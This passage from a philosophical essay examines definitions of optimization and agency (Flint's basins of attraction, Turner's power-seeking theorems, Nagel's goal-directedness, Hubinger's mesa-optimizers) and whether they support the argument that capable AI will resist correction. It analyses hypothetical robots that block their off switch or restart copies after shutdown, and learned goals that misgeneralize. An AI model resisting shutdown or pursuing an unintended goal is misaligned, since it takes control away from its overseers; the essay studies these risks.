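Now suppose the configuration also includes a barrier, which is either absent or halfway up the track. There are 2,048 configurations, and the ball is at the bottom in two of them, one for each setting of the barrier. Without the barrier, a ball on its own reaches the bottom from all 1,024 cells. With the barrier, it reaches the bottom only from the 512 cells below it. The total is 1,536 configurations, which gives a score of log₂(1,536 ÷ 2), or about 9.6 bits. With the robot, the ball reaches the bottom from all 2,048, which gives 10 bits. The two systems in Flint's example differ only in the ability to overcome barriers,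 and that ability adds only about 0.4 bits to the score.

The example can also include the kind of perturbation that the risk argument is about. Suppose a person either does or doesn't reach for the robot's off switch just as the ball starts to move. There are now 4,096 configurations, four of which have the ball at the bottom. One robot lets the person switch it off, and the ball then rolls on alone. Another pushes the person's hand away and carries on.

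| System | Configurations from which the ball reaches the bottom | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ball alone | 3,072 of 4,096 | 9.6 bits |
| Ball with a robot that people can switch off | 3,584 of 4,096 | 9.8 bits |
| Ball with a robot that prevents people from switching it off | 4,096 of 4,096 | 10 bits |

On this scale, a robot that people can stop is about halfway between a plain ball and a robot that they can't stop. But anyone worried about AI will care far more about the difference between the two robots than the difference between the ball and the robot that people can stop. The scale has no sensible threshold for where danger starts.

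We could widen the gap between ball and robot by describing more obstacles. With ten separate barriers just above the bottom cell, each either present or absent, the ball alone scores about 1 bit, while the robot still scores 10. But this wider gap results from our choice of which barriers to list. The robot also scores 10 bits whether it can overcome one barrier or ten, because each barrier we add to the description doubles both the target set and the basin.

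The calculation also treats every configuration as equally important. A real track might have a barrier only one day in a thousand, in which case the ball would almost always succeed without help. Or someone trying to stop the ball might put the barrier just above the bottom every time.

The same difficulty came up in a forum exchange about bottle caps. One participant imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle, and suggested that it differs from an ordinary cap because it would stay on in far more circumstances, including hostile ones. Another asked how to count and weight circumstances, given that boulders outperform people at some tasks under realistic conditions. For example, a boulder is better than a person at staying in one place for a century.

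The mention of hostile circumstances seems to be the useful part of that suggestion. A commenter on Flint's essay recalled that the philosopher Daniel Dennett separates random perturbations from adversarial ones, which someone chooses to make the system fail. People who want to stop an AI will choose whatever is most likely to work, so an average over all circumstances is a poor guide to whether they will succeed.

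### Attempts at a better scale

The basin-to-target ratio is only one possible measure, and its failure on a toy track doesn't show that every measure will fail. But other proposed measures have had problems too.

Part of the trouble is that dummy variables can inflate any system's score. This can happen innocently if the track is outdoors, where each of the 1,024 cells may start out wet or dry and the sun eventually dries them all. Including this in the description adds 1,024 bits, so a ball rolling down a damp track scores 1,034 bits, while a robot that overcomes barriers on an indoor track scores 10.

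The commenter who raised this objection suggested applying Occam's razor by using the simplest suitable description of a system. That would probably remove the damp, but a simple description of the ball's usual behavior might also leave out the off switch. The commenter hoped that different observers' scores would at least agree to within a constant, but thought this might be impossible. The commenter also suggested considering how many other systems would reach the same target.

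*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* raises the further problem that "smaller" may mean little when there are infinitely many configurations. A square-root algorithm can start from any positive number and end up in a short interval around the answer. In the mathematician's sense of size, that interval contains exactly as many numbers as the whole positive line, though the algorithm has plainly done some work. Measuring length instead only partly helps. Because the positive line is infinitely long, an algorithm that gets within a billionth of the answer and one that only gets within a tenth would both score infinitely many bits.

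In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* and on Flint's track, the person who describes the system chooses what to count. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), tries to define a related quantity, a system's capacity to optimize, without relying on an observer. The example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules into one half of a box by opening and closing a small door. Because the laws of physics are reversible, the demon must keep a record of where the molecules came from, so the free space in its memory limits how much more sorting it can do. The usual definitions of entropy make this limit depend on someone's beliefs about the memory's contents. Daniel C instead uses the length of the shortest program that reproduces those contents. If the record has a pattern, the demon can compress it and free up space, whatever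 anyone believes.

This makes the measure more objective, though one still has to decide how to divide the system into distinguishable states, and the length of the shortest program depends slightly on the choice of computer. But it measures how much optimization a system has room to do, so an empty hard drive scores high even though it doesn't resist anything.

*Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, takes a more abstract approach. It looks for a formula that compares what happens after an action with what would have happened by default, given how much someone values each outcome. The formula should satisfy six requirements:

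- It changes smoothly when its inputs do.
- It doesn't depend on the units in which we measure value.
- It doesn't depend on where we set the zero point of value.
- It gives zero if the action leaves the expected value unchanged.
- It rises whenever the expected value after the action rises.
- Its score for an uncertain result is the average of its scores for the possible outcomes.

The paper proves that any formula meeting all six requirements is just the expected value, shifted and rescaled so that the default counts as zero, even though each requirement sounds harmless. Such a formula measures how well things turned out for the optimizer, which we could measure without a theory of optimization. The paper treats this as moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets all six requirements.

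They also suggest avoiding this problem by dropping the averaging requirement and using a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, which credits an action with the smallest disturbance to the default that would have produced a result at least as good. On the track with one barrier, if every configuration is equally likely, the ball reaches the bottom by default 75 percent of the time. The smallest disturbance that raises this to 100 percent is log₂(1 ÷ 0.75), again about 0.4 bits. So even a measure designed to isolate the robot's contribution gives it little credit for overcoming barriers, because the ball would usually have reached the bottom anyway.

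A commenter questioned whether a measure of optimization should follow expected value. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Under the requirements, the job scores higher, although the robbery seems to take at least as much optimization. Someone replied that perhaps only useful optimization should count. That is a reasonable way to judge a career, but for safety it matters much more whether someone could get away with the robbery.

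### Obstacles, damage and off switches

One commenter compared an AI to a metal bar that is evening out its temperature. Removing a tiny piece of the bar doesn't stop it from conducting heat, but removing an equally small piece of a computer could disable the AI running on it, so the bar is much tougher in this respect. The commenter concluded that the definition needs some measure of how interesting a case of optimization is, because an AI that competently pursues complex goals is clearly a more interesting optimizer than a bar.

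We can answer the objection without measuring interest, because the bar and the AI are robust to different perturbations. If someone saws the bar in two and separates the halves, each half evens out on its own, and they may settle at different temperatures. The bar has no other way to reach a uniform temperature, while a capable AI may try another route if one is blocked. Each system withstands some perturbations that the other doesn't, so which is more robust depends on which perturbations we care about.

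Alex Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) takes a similar view. Altair doubts that there is a single intuitive measure of robustness, because a system is much more sensitive to changes in some parts of its state than in others. Flipping a bit that stores a minus sign can wipe out everything an optimizer would have achieved, while moving a particle on the other side of the world will almost never matter, unless the particle becomes a cosmic ray that later flips that bit.

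Off switches are the most important case of this unevenness. Another commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that flicking a switch is a tiny physical change that can stop a very powerful optimizer. If we measure perturbations by their physical size, every AI with a working off switch is extremely fragile. The commenter argued that we can't measure them in a more interesting way without already knowing which part of the system is doing the optimizing. This is a serious problem for Flint, who wanted a definition that didn't require identifying such a part.

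In a draft, Altair suggests a way to find that part without assuming it at the start. His example is a "glider gun", a Game of Life pattern that keeps firing off small moving patterns called gliders. The test is to flip one cell of the board, run the game for 1,000 steps and count the gliders, then do the same for each of the remaining cells. Altair had not yet run this calculation, but expected most flips either to make no difference or to destroy nearly all of the output. The optimizer is then located in the cells where changes are destructive. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, though it doesn't restore a single scale. It shows where the system is fragile, and an off switch should be one of the weak points.

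Such weak points aren't inevitable, since a well-built AI might keep working after a server fails or a disk becomes corrupted. Flint agreed with a reader who made this point, and thought people should build AI systems that return to a stable state after damage to their own machinery. But robustness to damage can also become robustness to shutdown. If a program runs on twenty servers and restarts a copy whenever one fails, it also restarts a copy when an administrator unplugs a machine, even if it doesn't understand what the administrator wants or have any view about its own survival. Its designers can still include a command that stops every copy at once, and tolerating hardware failures doesn't make the program ignore that command.

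The same choice arises with changes of goal. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* points to a tension between robustness and retargetability, using a pattern that works as a general-purpose computer. Changing the pattern's input can make it compute something else, so it isn't robust to surroundings that change its input. Giving an AI a new goal relies on a similar gap in its robustness. An AI that withstood every perturbation would also withstand attempts to correct it, so a developer who wants a reliable but correctable system has to make it robust to some changes but not to others.

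A system can be very robust to obstacles without being at all robust to shutdown. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, keeps steering toward a win against opponents who do everything they can to prevent it, but it does nothing to stop someone from closing the program. A commenter in another discussion rated AlphaGo a stronger optimizer than a language model that has had only its initial training, because the language model's behavior changes radically when someone changes its prompt. That seems right on Flint's definition if we treat a new prompt as a perturbation, but it would be strange to conclude that AlphaGo is the more dangerous of the two.

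An AI that has never resisted shutdown might be unable to resist or unwilling to, and we can't tell which from its behavior alone. Similarly, Shah remarked that he might be capable of locking puppies in cages but wouldn't do it, so someone who looked only at his behavior couldn't tell that he was capable. As AI systems become more capable, those that were merely unable to resist may start to, despite their past good behavior, while those that were unwilling need not change. Flint's definition leaves out motivation, as Shah noted with regret, so we can't use it to distinguish these cases, nor can we use the degree of robustness measured so far.

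The argument from degree works at the extreme, because a system that withstands every perturbation also withstands being switched off. But no real system withstands everything, and a system that doesn't can be robust to barriers without being robust to shutdown, or the reverse. The obedient robot gets past barriers but can be switched off. The ball on its own can't get past a barrier, but nobody can switch it off because it has no switch. A commenter on *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* gives the example of two planets on a collision course twenty light-years away, which will collide whatever anyone on Earth does.

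To infer that a system will resist shutdown from the fact that it overcomes obstacles, we therefore need to know how it overcomes them. If it has spare copies that restart automatically, they could also restart after a shutdown. A system rewarded in training for finishing tasks despite interruptions could learn to get around the interruptions themselves, including shutdown. A system that predicts what will happen if it loses power might also protect its switch in order to finish its task, but then its planning would explain the resistance, and its high degree of robustness would be a consequence of that planning.

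## Counting balls as optimizers and reserving danger for agents

Someone can also grant that a ball optimizes without claiming that stronger optimizers are more dangerous. On this view, most optimizing systems are harmless, and the AI systems worth fearing belong to a smaller class of optimizers, the agents. Similarly, cobras are dangerous even though grass snakes are harmless, and a biologist studying cobras may do well to start with what all snakes have in common. But we know that venom is what makes cobras dangerous. To defend the risk argument similarly, we need to know what agents have that balls lack, and why it would make agents resist correction.

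Altair treats optimization as a weaker notion than agency, one that covers balls rolling into basins and probably solar flares. He expects the really dangerous AI systems to be agents. He is glad that many researchers are trying to define agents directly, but suspects that things would be a lot clearer if everyone first agreed on an account of optimization.

Altair's two standard examples take place on an imaginary foggy planet. Scientists drop simple probes all over it and find that they end up in clusters, because the surface is full of huge craters and the probes roll to the bottom. Later, a robotic mission loads samples into a rocket that flies them back to Earth. Altair counts both as optimizing systems. The probes would reach the bottom of a crater almost regardless of what is inside them. The rocket, however, depends on sensors, computers and cooling systems, and must be built in a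 very particular way even to leave the ground.

The rocket achieves something far more impressive than the crater does, but it isn't obviously an agent. It could fly home on a fixed program, and nothing in Altair's description suggests that it would ignore a command from mission control to shut down its engines. So intricacy can't be what separates agents from other optimizers.

### What "trying" might mean

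Dovetail takes the same position as Altair. *Defining optimization* considers the objection that simple systems with attractors are poor examples of optimization. It accepts that attractors do represent optimizers, but says agents are the more interesting kind. Another page of the same wiki, *Optimization*, adds that agents seem especially dangerous because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to bring about the changes in question. That is plausible, but "trying" needs a definition too, because the ball would also count as trying if the word meant only that a system keeps heading for the same place after a push.

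Flint also treats agents as a subset of optimizing systems, and conceded in the exchange about the black hole that the definition did not yet explain what agency is. That is not a problem for a definition meant to be broad, but anyone who wants to argue that agents are dangerous still needs a definition of agents.

Finding the part of a system that does the optimizing isn't enough to identify an agent. Dovetail's page *Optimizer* suggests comparing two states that differ only within one region. If the system converges from one state but not the other, that is good evidence that the region is responsible for the optimizing. Flint's robot passes this test when a barrier blocks the slope, because the ball reaches the bottom only if the robot is there. The valley also passes, because a ball on a flat plain stays where it is.

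*Optimizer* describes agents as a type of optimizer, assuming that they succeed. An agent that usually fails may therefore not be an optimizer for its goal. A chess player who nearly always loses has no tendency to bring about wins, so the player isn't an optimizer for winning, but is surely an agent. The same would be true of an AI that usually failed when it tried to prevent a shutdown, and people would still want to know about it.

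Researchers have proposed several clearer criteria for agency. Each must exclude the ball, include the AI systems that people fear, and give a reason to expect those systems to resist correction.

### Retargetability

One candidate is retargetability. In *The ground of optimization*, a system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target. Changing a few memory registers in a robot that carries a vase can make it carry the vase somewhere else, but generally no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place. A tree lies in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once. Flint suggests that retargetability may point to something like an agent.

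A writer on LessWrong proposed a similar test for "optimizer" based on description length. Something is an optimizer if, for a wide range of goals, describing how to modify it to pursue a goal takes far fewer words than describing a system for that goal from scratch. A toaster fails because its parts help little in building anything that doesn't make toast. A commenter pointed out that some chess programs would fail too, if they consist of many hand-written rules about chess and can't easily switch to checkers. The writer replied that any planning algorithm in such a program would still be reusable. That is true, but a program that consisted only of rules would have no planning algorithm to reuse.

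The chess program shows that a test based on retargetability can exclude very capable systems, some of which might be dangerous. Suppose engineers built an AI whose goal was spread so thoroughly through its workings that no small change could alter it. The test would place this AI closer to the ball than a robot is, even though the AI would be harder to correct than the robot. Flint presents retargetability as a source of control, since people can steer a system if they can find changes that match its target to their own goals.

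It also covers systems that nobody fears, such as thermostats. A person can retarget a thermostat by turning its dial. That movement may seem too large to count as microscopic, but a digital thermostat stores its set temperature in a few bits of memory, just as the robot stores its destination.

A less familiar counterexample comes from robotics. Ratliff, Van Wyk and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Fabrics*, develop a theory of controllers that move a robot as if it were a physical object sliding through a landscape with friction. The simplest case is an ordinary damped mechanical system. For one moving part with mass *m*, position *x*, velocity *v* and acceleration *a*, the equation is

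*m* × *a* = −(slope of *V* at *x*) − *b* × *v*

where *V* is a potential, which plays the part of height in a valley, and *b* is the strength of the damping. The total energy, ½*mv*² + *V*(*x*), changes at the rate −*bv*². It therefore falls whenever the part is moving, until the part comes to rest at a low point of *V*. If a designer replaces *V* with a different potential, the same system will settle at a low point of the new one.

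An optimization fabric generalizes this. The designer builds behaviors such as avoiding obstacles into the fabric and expresses the task's goal as a separate potential. The fabric shapes the route, and the robot provably ends up at a local minimum of the potential. Ratliff and colleagues designed a fabric by hand that makes a three-joint arm lift off the floor, move to a region above its target and come down from there.

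Such an arm is much like a ball in a valley whose shape a programmer can change. Changing a few numbers sends it to a new destination, so it is at least as retargetable as Flint's robot. But it will stop in the nearest hollow even if a deeper one lies beyond a rise, and nothing in its equations responds to a person who cuts the power. A test of retargetability excludes an ordinary ball but includes this arm, even though being programmable doesn't make the arm resist interference.

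### The power-seeking theorem

A theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) seems to supply the missing reason. The earlier counting argument about an agent with ten possible outcomes came from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which considered only agents that act optimally for some reward function. The 2022 theorem requires only retargetability, not optimality.

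Their introductory example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes. If the character goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose a player assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order and picks the best. There are six possible orders:

| Value of the ghost | Value of the cherry | Value of the apple | Outcome chosen |
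|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

The character survives in four of the six cases. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's turns each assignment that favors death into one that favors survival, and swapping the ghost's value with the apple's turns it into another.

The theorem covers any decision-maker that takes a parameter setting, such as a row of this table, and returns the probability of each outcome. An orbit is the set of all rearrangements of one setting, so the six rows make up one orbit. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes. The decision-maker is *n*-fold retargetable from *A* to *B* if there are *n* ways to rearrange any setting that favors *A* so that it favors *B* instead, and the resulting settings are all permitted and all different. Every orbit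 then contains at least *n* times as many settings that favor *B* as settings that favor *A*, because if *k* settings favor *A*, the rearrangements yield *n* × *k* distinct settings that favor *B*. For Pac-Man, *n* and *k* are both 2.

In these papers, power is roughly the ability to do well under a wide range of reward functions. A character that stays alive can reach more outcomes than one that dies. If an AI can likewise reach more outcomes by staying switched on, a retargetable decision-maker will favor staying on under most of its settings.

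Turner and Tadepalli apply this to training using the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Far more screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the character leaves the first room than if it stays, so leaving is the better choice under most ways of rewarding the final screen. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the room, so changing the reward couldn't redirect it to anything outside. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably could be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power. They think agents in 2022 were safe to train mainly because those agents weren't competent enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes.

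The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that retargetability in Flint's sense makes a system resist correction. Flint asks whether a small change would redirect a system that is already running. Turner and Tadepalli apply retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the agent it produces. A training process that could have produced agents with many different goals might still produce one whose goal nobody can change.

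Their definition is also extremely broad, as they intend. It includes a decision-maker that ignores its parameters and picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random. This decision-maker survives two-thirds of the time under every setting, so no setting favors death and the condition about rearranging such settings holds trivially. But it isn't an optimizing system in Flint's sense, let alone an agent, because it isn't steering toward anything and would do nothing to recover if someone pushed it off course. One of the few things the definition excludes is a decision-maker that always picks death.

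Much also depends on whether the parameters redirect individual moves or final outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the character has five possible first moves, including climbing down a ladder. A decision-maker that takes the move with the highest immediate reward will, under most parameter settings, choose one of the other four. If climbing down is the only way to survive, the character will therefore tend to die, whereas retargetability over final outcomes would tend to keep it alive. Turner and Tadepalli accept this, and list retargetability over actions alone among the cases where their results are less concerning.

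The word "tend" in the title refers to a count of parameter settings, not to how one system behaves over time. The count treats every rearrangement of a reward function as equally relevant, but developers choose rewards for a purpose and test the results. Thorstad's Dreamland is also a problem, because a maximizer is retargetable toward whichever set holds more outcomes, even if those outcomes are harmless.

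Turner later expressed doubts about how people would use this work. In a forum post with the same title as the paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner still considers the results informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as how many diamonds their choices lead to, but thinks the usual worries about utility maximization are subtly misguided. Turner also thinks the 2021 paper strongly encourages readers to make the mistake of assuming that a trained agent pursues its reward. Reward changes an agent during training, and the agent may end up pursuing something else. This further weakens predictions of behavior based on counting reward functions, although an agent that cares about outcomes could have a reason to stay switched on whatever its training rewarded.

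### Learning

In a review of Flint's essay, Kosoy instead proposes learning as the missing ingredient, writing that "agency = optimization + learning". An optimizing system steers one particular world toward an outcome, while an agent, in Kosoy's sense, can do this in any of a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Kosoy finds this idea throughout the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies systems that learn from rewards, and in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal definition of intelligence.

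Suppose a door has two buttons. The left one opens it in one world, and the right one opens it in another. A machine that always presses the left button succeeds only in the first world. A machine that presses the left button, checks the door and then tries the right button succeeds in both.

A ball will roll to the bottom of almost any valley because the same response, rolling downhill, works in each one. If the lowest point lies beyond a ridge, the ball never gets there. Kosoy's condition, which requires success across a class of worlds, therefore excludes the ball as long as the class includes worlds that call for different responses.

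But the machine that tries both buttons meets the condition for a class of two worlds, and it is no more dangerous than a thermostat. Bacteria are a harder case, because when a new drug kills most of a population, any resistant cells survive and multiply, and the population comes to cope with a world its ancestors never met. If that counts as learning, the formula also covers epidemics, which Kosoy wanted to keep separate from AI risk. We could require success across a much wider class of worlds, but then agency would become a matter of degree, and we would have to choose which worlds to include.

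The formula does better at including the systems people fear. Kosoy asked for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, and complained that Flint had offered only a tree. The arm with an optimization fabric might be an example, because it converges on its goal but follows a fixed rule and learns nothing. But Kosoy was mainly concerned with systems powerful enough to change the course of history, and argued that agency can arise in these even when nobody designs it in, and would be hard for developers to avoid. If that is right, the first premise of the risk argument stays true when we replace "optimizers" with "agents".

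Learning helps less with the second premise. A system that learns may get around obstacles its designers never thought of, possibly including a shutdown procedure. Even if it can resist shutdown, that doesn't show that it will. Learning isn't necessary for resistance either, since an engineer could give a machine a fixed rule to lock the door whenever someone approaches its off switch.

How a learner responds to interruptions depends on what it has learned to achieve. Suppose people interrupt it in many of its training worlds, and training rewards only finished tasks. To succeed across those worlds, it must learn to overcome the interruptions. If training instead rewards stopping on request, the same ability to learn may help the system recognize unfamiliar requests to stop. Kosoy's formula describes both systems equally well.

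### Responding to what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose a valley had a hidden lift that carried anything moving downhill back up to the rim, and a chute that dropped anything moving uphill to the lowest point. A person who knew about them and wanted to reach the bottom would walk uphill. The ball would still roll downhill, so it isn't an agent.

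A thermostat alone isn't an agent either. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps it running as the room gets colder. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning they consider the training process the agent rather than the finished policy, because a trained policy generally stays the same if its actions begin to have different effects.

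This excludes the ball and the thermostat for a good reason, but it could also exclude some systems that people fear, at least once their training is over. It wouldn't exclude all of them, because a system can adapt during use without further training. For example, if a command that used to save files starts deleting them, a capable coding assistant may notice and use another command. The assistant would then be an agent with respect to changes it can detect, but perhaps not with respect to others.

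The definition also suggests a way to distinguish two kinds of resistance that measures of robustness could not tell apart. Suppose engineers disconnect a robot's off switch and let the robot find out. If it used to keep people away from the switch but now lets them press it, it was guarding the switch because of what the switch did. By contrast, the program that restarts a copy of itself whenever a server fails would go on starting copies even if they no longer did anything useful.

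However, a system can be an agent in this sense without resisting shutdown. Suppose a robot's designers want it to press its own off button on request, and someone moves the button across the room. If the robot crosses the room to press it, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. This ability to adapt makes the robot an agent, and it also helps the robot shut down.

### Nagel and the pendulum

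The philosopher Ernest Nagel faced much the same problem decades earlier, when he tried to say what makes biological processes goal-directed. He began with two conditions. A process is plastic if it can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts to whatever threatens to keep it from the goal. A standard example is how mammals keep the water content of their blood at about 90 percent. If that level rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

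Plasticity and persistence together are very close to Flint's definition and have the same problem. A marble in a bowl and a pendulum slowing to rest both meet the two conditions, which Bedau calls the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel would not accept the marble as goal-directed. He wrote that if the term applied to nearly every process, it "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous".

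Nagel therefore added a third condition. The variables that govern the process must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. A pendulum fails this condition because, when a gust pushes it aside, the laws of mechanics make the pull back toward the middle depend on how far aside it is.

Nagel's example of a system that passes is a steam engine with a Watt governor, a device whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the supply of steam. Without a connection between them, the engine can run at any speed while the arms are at any angle. The two vary together only because someone built a machine that links them. *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* calls the three requirements reasonable.

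Bedau tries several readings of the independence condition and finds a counterexample to each. If it requires only two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band meets it, because the local temperature changes the band's length and can't be derived from gravity. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet meets it. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond to the blood and not to each other.

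Nagel's most careful version requires the disturbance and the correction to be independent except for any connection created by the system's own structure. Bedau answers that the marble meets this condition too. If the sides of the bowl are cut off, a push no longer produces a force that brings the marble back, so the correction depended on the bowl's structure as well as on gravity.

This seems right, and it means Nagel needs a firm distinction between laws of nature and arrangements of matter that happen to obey them. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012), Nagel accepted that independence is relative to the laws we know. He had also observed in 1961 that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and that scientists reclassify systems as their knowledge improves.

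Even if Nagel could exclude the marble, his condition wouldn't identify the dangerous systems. The robot arm that moves like a sliding object with friction meets the condition, just as the governor does, because if someone disconnects its computer, the arm can be in any position while the motors exert any force. A real object sliding through a landscape of the same shape would fail the condition on Nagel's intended reading. Yet the two could move in exactly the same way, and neither would try to stop a person reaching for an off switch.

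Bedau doubts that any amount of added complexity makes a system goal-directed. His example is a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, swinging above an electromagnet in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes of its motion are very indirect, but it has no goal. Bedau proposes that a goal-directed system must do something of value for someone or something. A marble in a bowl has no goal by itself, but if it served as part of an animal's organ of balance, it would belong to a goal-directed system.

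This is an attractive account of organs and tools, but it doesn't fit the risk argument well. The AI that people worry about might put enormous effort into an outcome that benefits nobody. If it also has no interests of its own, then on Bedau's account it isn't goal-directed, no matter how hard it is to stop. The claim that such an AI must have interests would need a separate argument, because Bedau's paper is not about machines.

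### Whether this answers the objection

If one of these marks, or a better one, did pick out the agents, the first two premises of the three-step argument would be that advanced AI systems will be agents and that agents resist correction. Nobody has to call the ball an agent, so it would no longer be a counterexample to the second premise, and to that extent the position answers the objection.

The revised argument no longer depends on the word "optimizer", so it would be just as strong if balls didn't count as optimizers. Altair and Flint concede little by this, since neither inferred danger from optimization alone. The change matters more to anyone who concludes from an AI's reliability in reaching its target that it will resist shutdown.

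Changing the word doesn't prevent equivocation either. A developer could show that a system is an agent because it learns, and then assume that it will resist being switched off because "agents" do. The claim that agents resist being switched off still needs support, and defining a subclass of optimizers by learning or retargetability doesn't provide it.

The broader class may still be worth studying, as Altair thinks, because whatever holds for all optimizing systems also holds for every agent that is one. For example, every optimizing system, including the ball, has a basin of attraction with an edge, so some disturbance would stop it. This is mildly reassuring about AI, but we still wouldn't know whether people could produce that disturbance when they needed to.

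## Requiring an internal search

Convergence, retargetability and learning all concern how a system behaves, or would behave if something changed. Another way to exclude the ball is to require that the system work in a certain way internally. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued for this after considering a bottle cap and a liver, which can both look like optimizers from the outside.

Filan was criticizing a family of definitions that includes Yudkowsky's. On these definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that it ends up much higher than it would have if the system had not existed or had acted randomly. A bottle cap is only a rigid object that somebody made in a useful shape, but these definitions seem to count it as optimizing for keeping water in the bottle, because water stays in a capped bottle far more reliably than in an open one.

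Filan did not find the cap fully convincing as a counterexample, because Yudkowsky can reply that "rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than "optimizer" does. Filan's liver is harder to dismiss because it is very complicated. Without it, Filan could not earn any money, and given how the rest of the body works, the liver could do hardly anything else that would make Filan much richer. Yet it would be odd to say that the liver optimizes Filan's bank balance.

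Readers tried to repair the definitions without referring to a system's internal workings. One suggested that the bottle cap and the liver are only downstream from real optimizers, the cap's designer and evolution. Filan answered that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader required an optimizer to sense something, to have at least two options, and to connect the two in a way that tends to increase some objective. This excludes the cap, which senses nothing, and the liver, which responds to blood but not to a bank balance. However, it includes the bubbles in a pot of boiling water if we say that a bubble has the option of moving some way other than up.

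Filan also had a practical reason to look inside the system. Suppose a programmer trains a neural network to control something and doesn't realize that the network itself has started optimizing for a goal that only happened to match the reward during training. The programmer would want to find this out before using the network. With a definition that people can apply only by running the system and watching it, the programmer would find out too late.

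Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the cap's basin of attraction is no larger than its target set. Flint treats the liver much like the parts of the tree. A person trying to make money and the economy together form an optimizing system, and the liver is only one of many parts this system needs.

The colleague who redescribed the satellite and the billiard table objected to the first answer because Flint had chosen a basin that contains only water already in the bottle, and nothing forces that choice. A bottle in a sealed room could have a cap that lets molecules in but not out. Every molecule in the room would eventually hit the cap and end up inside, so this bottle is an optimizing system. Such a cap would violate the second law of thermodynamics if it had no source of energy, but the objection doesn't depend on the cap. An open bottle of silica gel also gathers moisture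 from the air of a sealed room, and gives off heat as it does so. The convergence definition therefore excludes an ordinary capped bottle and includes a bottle of silica gel, though neither is dangerous.

### An objective inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposes a definition of the kind Filan wanted. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score well on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not the results it gets. By this definition, the bottle cap isn't an optimizer, but its designer was, because the designer searched through possible caps. Most networks that classify images aren't optimizers either, although training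 optimized them to make few errors.

The ball fails this test because it has no candidates and no way to score them. Flint's square-root program passes because it uses gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues count as a search. The program's estimate also moves downhill, but the program contains a formula for the curve and uses it to choose each step, whereas the ball contains no description of the valley.

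The paper is mostly about situations with two optimizers. Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of the network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to score candidates the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses in that search is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

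"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes both the base objective and the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is what an ideal observer would infer from the system's behavior. In some sense, everything has a behavioral objective. A bottle cap's could be "behave exactly like a bottle cap", which is true but not useful to know.

Like Soares, they use evolution as an illustration, but they offer it only as an analogy. Plants respond with heuristics that evolution selected in advance, but human brains also search, using their own objectives.

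*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which still uses the 2019 notion, gives the usual reason why training might produce a search that nobody asked for. A model that must handle a wide variety of inputs may do better by working out a good answer each time than by memorizing one for every situation. Hubinger adds, in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, that search is a fairly simple procedure and works well in unfamiliar cases. These reasons don't prove that training will find a search, but together they make it reasonable to look for one.

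### The maze with red doors

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective gives it 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the doors are red, so the agent earns the same rewards whether it aims to reach a door or to reach something red. It then enters a maze where the doors are blue and some red objects aren't doors. The table also includes, for comparison, a model that has only memorized routes.

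| What the model learned | In training | In the new maze |
|---|---|---|
| To search for a route to a door | Reaches the red door | Reaches a blue door |
| To search for a route to something red | Reaches the red door | Reaches a red object |
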